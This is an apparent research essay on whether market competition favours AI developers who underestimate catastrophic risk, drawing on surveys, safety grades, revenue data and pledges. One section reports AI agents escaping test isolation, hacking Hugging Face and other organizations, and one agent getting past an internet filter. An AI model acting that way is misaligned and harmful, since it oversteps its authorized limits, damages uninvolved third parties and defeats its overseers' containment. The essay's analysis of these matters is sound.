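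Others left without complaint. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who led the team with Leike, resigned the same week and said he was confident the company would build safe and beneficial AI. John Schulman, a co-founder who left in August 2024 to concentrate on making AI follow human intentions, said a lack of support for that work was not his reason for leaving.

These cases show that some worried people leave, but not that they leave at a higher rate than everybody else. People who resign in alarm have more reason to explain their departure publicly than people who leave for a better salary. But until May 2024 OpenAI discouraged such statements by asking departing staff to sign agreements not to criticize it and telling them that they could lose shares they had already earned if they refused. To measure any difference in these rates, a company would have to ask all its staff about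 risk regularly and compare those who later left with those who stayed.

Many worried staff have also stayed. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter about the pace of development. Far fewer people have publicly resigned over safety. The number of signers doesn't show what share of the workforce they make up or how much influence they have over decisions. A company could employ hundreds of worried people in its research teams while less worried people decide when to release a system.

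The effect of departures also depends on where people go. Leike and Schulman moved to Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021. When worried staff move between developers, the average level of worry across the industry stays the same, but the company they join becomes more cautious and the one they leave becomes less so. If a single company can do the harm, this sorting makes things worse, because the least cautious company is now less cautious than before. If influence over the whole field depends on having the best researchers, the sorting could instead strengthen the more careful company.

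### What company leaders have said about the risk

Several heads of frontier developers have not described the danger as small, although we would expect them to if competition brought people with low estimates of the risk to the top.

| Leader | Date | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | The bad case is "lights out for all of us" (no probability given) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | October 2023 | 10 to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization |
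| Elon Musk, xAI | March 2024 | 10 to 20% chance that AI ends humanity |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | Risk is not zero and probably not negligible (no probability given) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | September 2025 | 25% chance that things go really badly |

In May 2023 Altman, Amodei and Hassabis also signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, has put the chance of such a catastrophe at effectively zero.

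Amodei's estimate, and probably Musk's, is higher than the typical researcher's. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites an AI Impacts survey in which about 40% of researchers gave more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, so most gave 10% or less. The comparison is rough, because the questions differed and an offhand remark in an interview isn't a careful forecast. Still, the best-known examples contradict the claim that leaders openly state lower risks than other people in the field.

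### How a worried leader can still underweight risk

A leader can think the risk from AI in general is high and still underestimate the risk from their own company. Suppose the average company would create a 20% chance of catastrophe if it were in the lead, and everyone knows this. Many people consider founding a company, and each of their companies would be exactly as dangerous as the average. Each person estimates the risk from their own company with a random error, which has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and founds the company if the estimate is below 20%.

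About half of them become founders, and their estimates of the chance of catastrophe average 16%. A founder who gave that estimate in an interview would sound frightened but would be underestimating the danger by 4 points. Entry has selected for people who overrate their own company's safety relative to other companies', and asking them about the overall danger of AI would not reveal this.

A similar problem arises when a leader justifies taking part by what would happen otherwise. Suppose a chief executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks it would be 26% if the company closed, because more careless rivals would take its place. Continuing then looks like the responsible choice. But if closing the company would reduce the chance to 24%, continuing is a mistake. The decision depends on a difference of a percentage point or two that nobody knows how to measure, so a leader who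 wants to continue could easily misjudge it in favor of continuing. An outsider can learn almost nothing from the 25% estimate about whether this has happened.

A high overall estimate of risk can also have little effect on a company's decisions if the company considers each decision separately. If a 25% chance of catastrophe came in equal parts from 50 releases, each release would carry a chance of about 0.6%. A company might consider that too small to delay any one release, and after 50 such decisions it would have accepted the whole 25%.

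Leaders who say the risk is high are not necessarily underweighting it. In the race models, a leader can believe the danger is real and still prefer to compete. A leader may also think the benefits justify the danger, or be right that the company makes the industry safer. A company's decisions would be better evidence, such as whether it says before a test which results would stop a release, and then keeps to that.

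### Why AI experts disagree

Field surveyed 111 people with experience in AI to find out why their views of the danger differ so much. Most of the 1,090 people he invited had published papers at a leading machine learning conference, and about 10% replied. Two-thirds of the respondents were academic researchers, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Respondents fell into two groups. The first saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to believe that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that other people overstated the risk of catastrophe. The second saw AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, and expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves. The first group also wanted artificial general intelligence sooner than the second did.

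Respondents agreed on some points. Most (77%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, although 43% agreed that people generally overstate them. Only 17% thought that safety work often slows progress and wastes time.

If competition selects developers who underweight risk, people in industry should be less worried than academics. In the survey, average agreement that people overstate catastrophic risk, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The difference between industry and academia is in the expected direction, but with only 18 people from industry it could easily be due to chance. People in industry were, however, the least likely to call safety work a waste of time. The survey did not separate out employees of frontier developers, so it is only weak evidence about the views of people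 who work there.

Field's main finding is that the least worried respondents knew the least about AI safety research. For example, 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as staying in operation. Among people familiar with scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% thought we can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of those less familiar with it.

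Field suggests that much skepticism comes from not knowing this research. If so, a developer's staff might underestimate the danger because they have never studied the arguments. But familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought others overstate catastrophic risk. Causation could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers.

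The survey included a small experiment in which respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random. Three warned about the dangers of AI or other technologies, and one was an ordinary news article. Respondents were slightly more concerned afterward, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. This is some evidence against the idea that skeptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, though reading a short passage can't replace years of study.

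### Selection among people who warn of risk

Most of the safety researchers in Field's survey came from a single AI safety fellowship, which few people would join if they thought the danger was imaginary. Selection can therefore raise the average risk estimate among people who study AI catastrophe, just as it can lower the average among people who build AI.

Suppose that a third of all AI researchers put the risk at 2%, a third at 8% and a third at 20%, for an average of 10%. If a researcher's chance of going into safety research is proportional to their estimate, the safety researchers' estimates will average almost 16%. If AI companies hire only from the two less worried groups, in equal numbers, their staff's estimates will average 5%. The two averages differ by a factor of about three, even though nobody has changed their estimate.

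An outsider could not tell from this disagreement which group was closer to the truth. The actual risk could be 5%, as the companies estimate, or 16%, as the specialists do, or somewhere between. The disagreement is therefore not by itself evidence that the companies are wrong. The highest estimates deserve particular caution, such as computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99% chance of an existential catastrophe. A person who looks through many possible threats and studies the one that seems worst may also overestimate its danger because of the optimizer's curse.

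The specialists have the advantage of having spent more time on the question. People who study earthquakes probably worry about them more than other people do, and we would still ask them about earthquakes. But seismologists can test their predictions against thousands of past earthquakes, and specialists in AI catastrophe have no past catastrophes to use in this way. The specialists' knowledge gives their arguments more weight, but it doesn't show how far selection has shifted their average view.

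Researchers could measure both kinds of selection, and separate them from motivated reasoning, by asking students about the risk before they choose a career and then tracking where they work.

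## Whether cautious AI companies have lost ground

AI companies already differ enough in their safety practices for us to compare how they have done. If competition selects developers who underweight risk, companies with weaker practices should have gained on the others in capability, revenue or funding. A company's size alone is poor evidence, because a careless company may have been large before it became careless. We need to know which companies grew after the differences appeared.

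Safety practice is also only a proxy for a developer's estimate of the risk, because outsiders can grade a company's precautions more easily than its reasons for taking them.

### Five companies compared

For the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine AI companies in six domains, using evidence up to June 3. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The table shows the overall grades and scores of five of the companies, where an A is 4 and an F is 0.

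The numbers beside two of the models are September 2026 test scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The highest score it gave any model that month was 58. The revenue figures and market shares come from *Tròn 4 năm ChatGPT ra đời* (2026), an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên. The market shares are estimates by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic.

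| | Grade, December 2025 | Grade, July 2026 | Leading model, September 2026 | Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | Share of business AI market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Claude Opus 5.5 (58) | $17.0 billion | 55% |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | GPT-6 Astra (53) | About $10 billion | 31% |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Gemini 4 Argon | No comparable figure | 9% |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Muse Spark | No comparable figure | 5% or less |
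| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Grok 4.6 | No comparable figure | 5% or less |

The companies with better grades have larger market shares, the opposite of what the selection effect predicts. If grades and shares were unrelated, the three best-graded companies would rank in this order by share, ahead of the other two, only about one time in 60.

But Anthropic, the company with the best safety grade, comes third on two other measures of success. In an August survey, 162 businesses named their main platform for running AI agents, and 33% chose OpenAI, 24% Google and 11% Anthropic (Marshall 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Many businesses that use Anthropic's platform mainly build on another one. In May 2026, ChatGPT had more than a billion monthly users, Google's Gemini had 662 million and Anthropic's Claude had 245 million.

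Five companies are too few to show whether cautious developers lose ground, especially when one product can change the ranking. Much of Anthropic's recent growth came from Claude Code, a tool that writes software. If a less careful company had thought of it first, the table might seem to support the selection effect.

The grades also partly measure how much companies disclose. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that companies control what they publish, which makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. xAI didn't answer the institute's questionnaire for this edition, while the other four companies in the table did. Its fall from a D to an F may therefore reflect a lack of disclosure as well as worse conduct.

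Disclosure probably doesn't explain the whole ranking. The order of the five companies stays the same without information sharing, one of the six domains. Their averages across the other five domains are about 2.4, 2.0, 1.8, 1.0 and 0.3. The current harms domain, which includes tests of how the models behave, relies most on measured results. Anthropic has a B- there, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have a C, Meta has a D- and xAI has an F.

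The length of a company's risk disclosures is a poor guide to how carefully it tests its models, because companies write them partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risk factors. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, devoted 38 of more than 250 pages.

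The table also doesn't show any selection that happened before these companies reached the frontier. The best overall grade is a C+, and no company has more than a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling future systems at least as capable as people. A company that would have earned an A might have decided not to build such systems. All five companies could then be less cautious than the people who stayed out, even if the most cautious of the five is now winning.

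### The growth of Anthropic

At the beginning of 2025, Anthropic's annual run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $1 billion. By the end of July 2026 it was above $65 billion, according to a source cited by Reuters. That is a doubling about every three months. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13 billion, almost three times Anthropic's, but Anthropic passed OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026.

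Anthropic counts all sales made through cloud companies as revenue, while OpenAI leaves out the share that goes to intermediaries, according to Minval Politika's *Битва ИИ-гигантов*, a summary of an article from *The Economist*. This difference probably exaggerates Anthropic's lead, but the lead would disappear only if intermediaries received about 41% of Anthropic's reported revenue for the third quarter.

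Anthropic's growth is evidence against a strong version of the selection effect, in which a company that takes more precautions than its rivals soon falls behind, but it is consistent with a weaker version. In the earlier example of two developers with fixed budgets, the cautious developer could keep up despite spending more on safety if it had a larger budget. Similarly, Anthropic may have been good enough at building coding tools to make up for any disadvantage from its precautions.

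Another explanation is that customers pay for reliability, as described in the first section. Some of Anthropic's safety work may therefore not have hurt its business, because that work also made the models more useful to companies.

Prices provide a little evidence for this. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic took a hard line on discounts for business customers who used up the tokens (units of text) they had bought, while OpenAI was more flexible. Anthropic's revenue still grew quickly, so many customers evidently thought its models were worth the price. But they may have been paying for better code rather than for caution. Buyers can easily tell whether a program works, and have much less reason to ask whether the developer could contain a future model that tried to escape.

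Anthropic has lost some business because of its caution. Concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its models and lost the contract. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an Agence France-Presse story, says the Pentagon also banned the company over disagreements about AI safety. The Pentagon selected against a developer because of its restrictions, without waiting to see whether they were necessary.

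In April 2026 Anthropic also limited its most capable model, Mythos, to a few trusted organizations because the model was so good at finding security flaws. In June the government barred the company from offering Mythos to foreigners, then lifted the ban on June 30. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 144% between the first and second quarters. We can't know how much it would have risen without these restrictions, but they didn't stop the company from overtaking its main rival.

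Some of Anthropic's revenue also goes to SpaceX, which owns xAI, the company with the worst grade in the table. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes agreements under which Anthropic will rent up to $120.5 billion of computing power from SpaceX's AI business. It will pay about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available. This money could help pay for xAI's future models, although xAI can't train on the chips while Anthropic is renting them. A careful company can therefore win customers without driving a less careful competitor out of the market.

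### Safety pledges that depend on rivals

Other evidence seems to support the selection effect. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous levels of capability. Some of them made pausing conditional on their competitors' behavior.

Anthropic made the clearest change. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in September 2023, Anthropic had to introduce specified safeguards if a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company was supposed to pause. In February 2026 it replaced this policy with one that has no unconditional pledge to pause.

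Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation, so test results were doing little to persuade governments to act. Third, a company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that said security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

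A later version of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), adds a reason close to the selection argument. It says that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and responsible developers would no longer be able to do safety research at the frontier. It also says that this situation has not yet arisen.

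Anthropic loosened its policy because it expected careful developers to fall behind if they paused. This is an incentive effect, since the same company changed its conduct because of its rivals. It would have been a selection effect if Anthropic had kept its pledge, paused, and lost its place to a developer that continued. So the belief that competition rewards carelessness can make developers less careful even while a relatively careful company is gaining customers.

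The policy also gives outsiders a rare way to see how much rivals affect Anthropic's plans. It lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors alongside what it thinks every frontier developer should do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic expects to meet both standards. For models that could help a well-funded team develop new weapons of this kind, it promises at least its current level of protection, applied to a wider range of uses. Its recommendation for the industry is stricter and would probably require security that could stop even well-resourced attackers from stealing the model.

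Anthropic has also promised to follow the stricter recommendations if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing so too. It has therefore described how it would act with and without careful rivals, and an outsider needs that comparison to identify the effect of incentives. Some of the stricter measures may be impossible for any company to carry out alone, so rivalry may not explain all of the difference.

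Motivated reasoning could also have contributed. Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to conclude that its old commitments were impractical, and it did so as the higher thresholds came closer. But it says it applied the safeguards when the tests were ambiguous. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers took a harsher view of the whole industry. In the institute's summary, the computer scientist Stuart Russell says that companies now plan to release new systems even when this is demonstrably unsafe.

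The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a similar condition, which allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that it wouldn't meaningfully increase the danger of severe harm. In August 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the incident at Hugging Face described below.

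If every company had such a clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry. That would make the industry more dangerous, but it would also weaken selection, because companies that matched their rivals' lower standards would no longer lose ground to them for being careful.

Competition has also raised standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that several companies now use automated filters against requests for help with biological weapons. These measures were affordable. Anthropic reports that it introduced its own stricter safeguards in May 2025 at a reasonable cost, but it retreated from commitments about more capable models, for which it expected safeguards to be much more expensive or impossible.

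Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 could put more pressure on these commitments. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's close reading of the company's filing, finds that Anthropic won't slow frontier AI development on its own and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to make AI that helps build better AI. In the same filing, Anthropic warns that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

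Outside shareholders will have limited power to make Anthropic move faster. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a voting structure that gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters. An independent trust generally elects a majority of the board, and the company's legal form requires it to weigh the public benefit against its shareholders' interests. If Anthropic loosens its policy again, outside shareholders probably won't have forced it to.

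### How developers misjudged their own containment

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic discovered that they had overestimated the barriers around models they were testing. These failures are some of the best evidence that frontier developers underestimate risk, because in each case a specific belief about a safeguard proved wrong.

In July, OpenAI was testing its AI agents' hacking skills when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

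OpenAI misjudged how well it had isolated the agents and may also have overestimated how quickly it would notice a failure. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI did not find that its own agents were the likely cause until July 20.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during tests of their hacking skills. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and Anthropic had set them up incorrectly, thinking the models could not reach real targets from inside them.

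Both companies then had further failures. By September 9, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident, Reuters reported. On September 20, an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's account of OpenAI's report. Anthropic's filing for its listing cites the recent incidents as examples of what can go wrong when AI acts with little supervision. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing also says the company can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

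The first section raised the possibility that the field as a whole exaggerates the danger. That is less likely, at least for containment, if several developers have trusted barriers that failed, as in these incidents. But we hear much more about barriers that fail than about those that hold, so we can't judge from a few failures how far the average estimate of the danger is from the truth.

The incidents are weaker evidence that competition selects for companies that overrate their containment. OpenAI and Anthropic both made this error despite their different reputations for caution, so, like the insurers' shared error, it can't explain which of them got ahead. If competition did select for it, the companies that overrated their containment most would have grown faster, and nobody has measured whether they did.

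We also can't rank companies by the number of incidents they disclose. A developer that runs fewer tests, watches them less closely or publishes less about them will report fewer failures. The Future of Life Institute says xAI's testing for dangerous capabilities has "gaping holes", so a lack of reported failures at xAI would be little reassurance.

The harm in these cases fell largely on other organizations. Hugging Face and the companies that Anthropic's models broke into had not agreed to take part in the tests. The developers' own customers could keep using their products much as before, so they had less reason to leave than an ordinary product fault would have given them.

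### What the companies paused

After the July incidents, both companies stopped some of their work. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had stopped external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

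OpenAI went further in September. After an agent got past the internet filter, the company said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. On September 28, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said his company had also delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns.

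These pauses are surprising if we take the companies' earlier statements literally. The Future of Life Institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the option of a pause on the condition that well-resourced developers in several countries all stop under the same verifiable terms. No company promised to pause first. Yet within a few months, both had paused some of their own work without such an agreement.

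These pauses were short, though, and followed incidents that the companies had caused themselves. Continuing might have led to more break-ins, lawsuits or government intervention, so the companies faced a more immediate risk than a possible future catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading firm that stops while its rival keeps racing also waits only until safety research or the rival catches up.

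### Whether the pauses cost customers

If pausing puts a company at a disadvantage, customers and investors should be moving away from the companies that paused. The table shows each company's revenue in the first three quarters of 2026, with growth since the previous quarter. The figures come from Thanh Niên. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* gives similar ones and credits OpenAI's figures to The Information.

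| | January to March | April to June | July to September |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5.7 billion | $6.7 billion (+18%) | About $10 billion (+49%) |
| Anthropic | $4.7 billion | $11.6 billion (+144%) | $17.0 billion (+47%) |

OpenAI's growth sped up in the quarter of its first pauses and the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply but was still about as fast as OpenAI's. The slowdown may have been worse late in the quarter. Anthropic's run rate of $65 billion at the end of July is equivalent to about $16 billion a quarter, and its revenue for the whole quarter was only slightly higher.

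Data on business spending also don't show customers leaving OpenAI in large numbers. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and expense software, tracks what its American business customers spend on AI. *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026) reported that Ramp's data suggested OpenAI was winning customers back by August 24, a month after it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (econlab, 2026) found that Ramp's customers spent 2.1% more on OpenAI's models in October than in September, and 0.5% more on Anthropic's.

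Over a longer period, both companies gained. In April, 34.4% of Ramp's customers paid Anthropic and 32.3% paid OpenAI. The German investment article *Anthropic Aktie* gives later figures of 44.8% and 40.6%. It warns that Ramp's customers include many technology and fast-growing companies and don't represent American business as a whole. Just 1% of the businesses account for 80% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group, so a few large customers could change total spending without most businesses changing their minds about either company.

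These results do not show that pausing did no commercial harm, because other things changed at the same time. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and gave businesses discounts, and Minval Politika reports that the discounts helped double OpenAI's revenue from business customers in the third quarter. Thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth mostly to models that customers liked less, and to complaints about how one of them retains data. Neither explanation involves the pauses.

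Both companies also paused during roughly the same weeks, so comparing them would hide any loss that pausing caused to both. A comparison with a rival that didn't pause would be a better test. *Anthropic Aktie* says xAI has been gaining business customers from a low base, and xAI released Grok 4.6 in August, during the same period. This is what we would expect if competition favored less cautious companies, but a small company can grow quickly for many reasons.

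The loss could also come later. OpenAI mostly paused training and testing, and kept selling its existing models. A pause in training reduces revenue only when a new model would otherwise have been ready. The clearest example of such a model is GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for release in October. Ramp's customers still increased their spending on OpenAI that month, but one month is too short to show whether customers will leave for a better model.

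OpenAI may have lost some ground in capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Artificial Analysis scored it five points above GPT-6 Astra. In late October, thezvi considered it clearly the best model available and expected that to last at least until OpenAI's next release. OpenAI might have closed this gap sooner with GPT-6.1 Astra. If so, it gave up a chance to lead because its own tests found a problem, though the company that benefited, Anthropic, has the highest safety grade in the table.

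Investors continued to fund both companies. OpenAI's valuation rose from $852 billion in March to $1.25 trillion in a funding round it completed in November, according to Thanh Niên. Bloomberg had reported in September that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, so some investors may have been less enthusiastic than it hoped. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering on November 19, the largest in history. Its shares rose 17% on the first day and fell 8.5% on the second.

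The pauses' effect on staff is harder to determine. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, but that total doesn't show who left or why. Most of the departures that employees have explained publicly, described in the previous section, happened before the pauses.

Another reason a careful company may gain little from a rival's mistakes is that, as Anthropic warns in its filing, a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. Shared harm of this kind prevents markets from correcting errors. In the months after the Hugging Face attack, though, the incident seems to have had little effect on the sales of either the company responsible or its main competitor.

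All these pauses lasted weeks or a few months. If one company alone slowed down as much as the common rule in Gan's model requires, it would miss several generations of models, and it is hard to tell from the record of 2026 how many customers it would keep.

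## The conditions under which the selection arises, and what changes them

The record of 2026 covers a handful of companies and a few short pauses, so it can't settle whether competition selects developers who underweight risk. Another approach is to identify the conditions the selection requires and check each one separately.

The argument implies that the first company to release a dangerous system will probably be one that underestimated the danger. It also implies that companies that underestimate danger will end up leading the industry. The first section's example of five developers illustrates only the first prediction, because it shows the optimist releasing first but doesn't mention customers or profits. A company can release too early and gain nothing from it, so the second prediction requires more conditions.

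### Six conditions

Competition can select developers who underweight risk only if developers judge the risk differently. They disagree about AI in general, with public estimates of the chance of catastrophe ranging from effectively zero (Yann LeCun) to 25% (Dario Amodei). But the argument depends on what each company believes about its own next system, and outsiders don't know how much those beliefs differ. Sharing test results would narrow the differences. A flawed test that everyone trusted would also narrow them, and would end the selection without making anyone safer.

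Caution must also slow developers down, because an optimist gains no time by skipping a precaution that takes none. Some precautions clearly take time, as OpenAI's pauses did. This condition would no longer hold if better methods made safety work quick. A rule that made every developer wait as long as the most cautious one would also remove the optimist's advantage.

If acting early brings no reward, an optimistic developer can still make the first harmful release but won't come to lead the industry by doing so. The rewards are less secure than talk of a race suggests. OpenAI had almost three times Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and lost the lead within two quarters. Still, investors evidently expect large rewards. Trout (2025) notes in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that in early 2025 they valued OpenAI at about 75 times its latest annual revenue.

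The optimist keeps its lead only if the harm comes late or falls partly on others. Either condition can be enough, as the comparison of the cautious and risky firms showed.

The selection also depends on developers failing to correct for what going first reveals. If they all corrected for this, as bidders do when they shade their bids, the most optimistic developer would still release first, but usually not too early. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies both have clauses on what to do if a rival is less careful, but these clauses don't require the company to treat rivals' holding back as a reason to doubt its own estimate.

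The last condition is that nobody outside the developer can stop a mistaken release. This is mostly true in the United States. A June 2026 executive order asks developers for a month of access to advanced models before release, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026), and an earlier draft asked for 90 days. The review is voluntary, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). But that same month the government barred Anthropic from offering its Mythos model to foreigners, so it can evidently block a release when it wants to, without examining every model first.

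### Product faults and rare catastrophes

These conditions hold better for some kinds of accident than for others. Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or third parties, and by whether they are small and frequent or large and rare. Large accidents are those that cause more than $100 million in damage. A chatbot giving a user bad advice is a small accident that hurts a customer. A model copying itself to other servers during testing and committing major cybercrimes is a large accident that hurts third parties. Large accidents can also hurt customers, as when a coding assistant introduces a bug that shuts down a widely used platform.

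Competition mostly leads developers to fix small, frequent faults in their products. Developers soon learn how often a fault occurs, so their estimates converge, and fixing it makes the product better. Trout gives the example of language models stating falsehoods as fact, which keeps banks from using them in their core business. A company that solved this problem would gain a large advantage.

However, customers don't notice every harm. Most don't know how a developer uses their data, and a chatbot can reinforce a user's delusions so gradually that the user never complains. Because these harms reach customers late, a company that underestimates them may keep growing for some time.

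For rare catastrophes, developers have no record to test their estimates against, and customers can't tell which company has taken better precautions. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question's examples also included everyday harms such as biased decisions, about as many wanted a higher priority, but fewer wanted a *much* higher one. Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. The evidence is weak because the survey only measured opinions about priorities, and the answers depend on how the question was worded.

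| Condition | What depends on it | Ordinary product faults | Rare catastrophes | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers judge the risk differently | Both predictions | Weak: use soon reveals the fault rate | Strong: no record to learn from | Pooled evidence, or an error everyone shares |
| Caution costs speed | Both predictions | Weak: fixing faults improves the product | Strong for precautions that customers can't see | Faster safety methods, or a common rule |
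| Early action brings rewards | Optimists leading the industry | Moderate: buyers can switch | Moderate: the prize is large, but early leads have not lasted | Sharing the prize |
| Harm comes late or falls on others | Optimists keeping their lead | Weak, except for slow or hidden harm | Strong | Liability and insurance |
| Developers don't correct for going first | Releases that come too early | Weak: they can learn from repeated faults | Probably strong | Adding a margin to one's own estimate |
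| Nobody outside can stop a release | Harm from a mistaken release | Moderate: buyers can stop using the product | Fairly strong in the United States, weaker in Europe | A regulator or evaluator with the power to block |

The ratings are judgments rather than measurements. Carelessness about ordinary faults gives a company little lasting advantage, while rare catastrophes meet most of the conditions for selecting developers who underweight risk. A developer could therefore be excellent at the kind of safety its customers pay for and still have become a leader partly by underestimating the other risks.

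### Making the developer pay

Liability makes a developer pay for harm to others, but doesn't correct its estimate of how likely that harm is. Suppose an accident would do $2 billion of damage, and the developer responsible would have to pay for all of it. If the five developers released today, the most optimistic, which puts the risk at 6%, would expect to pay $120 million, and the most worried, which puts it at 14%, would expect to pay $280 million. The true risk is 10%, so both should expect to pay $200 million. Liability therefore gives every developer a reason to be careful, but that reason is weakest for the developer that most underestimates the risk.

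An insurer that knew the true risk would charge both developers $200 million, plus its own costs and profit. Insurance therefore replaces each developer's estimate of the risk with the insurer's, and the developer starts paying before any accident happens.

Trout makes the most detailed case for regulating frontier AI this way. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells such insurance, though according to the article the company did not pay for the research. Trout also makes the selection argument directly, claiming that whoever is willing to build the most powerful AI agents fastest has probably underestimated the risks the most. The article supports this claim with research on founders in general, but the findings of that research are more mixed than the article suggests, as the section on founders showed.

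The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that a company can't pay out more than it has, so it needn't worry about larger damages. Trout considers a bill of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Such a bill could have bankrupted many AI start-ups in 2025, but it is less likely to bankrupt Anthropic now that the company has raised $81.3 billion in its stock market listing. Even in 2025, Trout doubted that limited assets were the main problem, and guessed that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would act much the same if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash. On this view, the race for market share and founders' overconfidence are bigger problems, and insurers are useful because their judgment is less distorted by either.

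But overconfident people buy too little insurance. If insurance were voluntary, the developers with the most realistic view of the danger would buy it, and the others would save the money. This is one reason Trout wants to make it compulsory.

A badly designed insurance requirement would achieve little. If it covered many companies and many kinds of harm, with limits of around $100 million, insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever they could and put little effort into each client. The largest developers would insure themselves through their own subsidiaries (captives), so the insurer's estimate of the risk would in effect be the developer's own.

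Trout prefers to require insurance only of the few developers at the frontier and only for named catastrophes, with at least $2 billion in coverage and no captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure). Insurers told Trout that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the sum insured, but the market would probably fail much above $500 million. The developers could then form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk among themselves.

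The premium alone might not slow developers down. At a 10% premium, $2 billion of coverage would cost $200 million a year, about 0.3% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The conditions attached to the coverage would probably matter more. An insurer can inspect a developer, require particular safeguards and refuse to cover one that won't adopt them.

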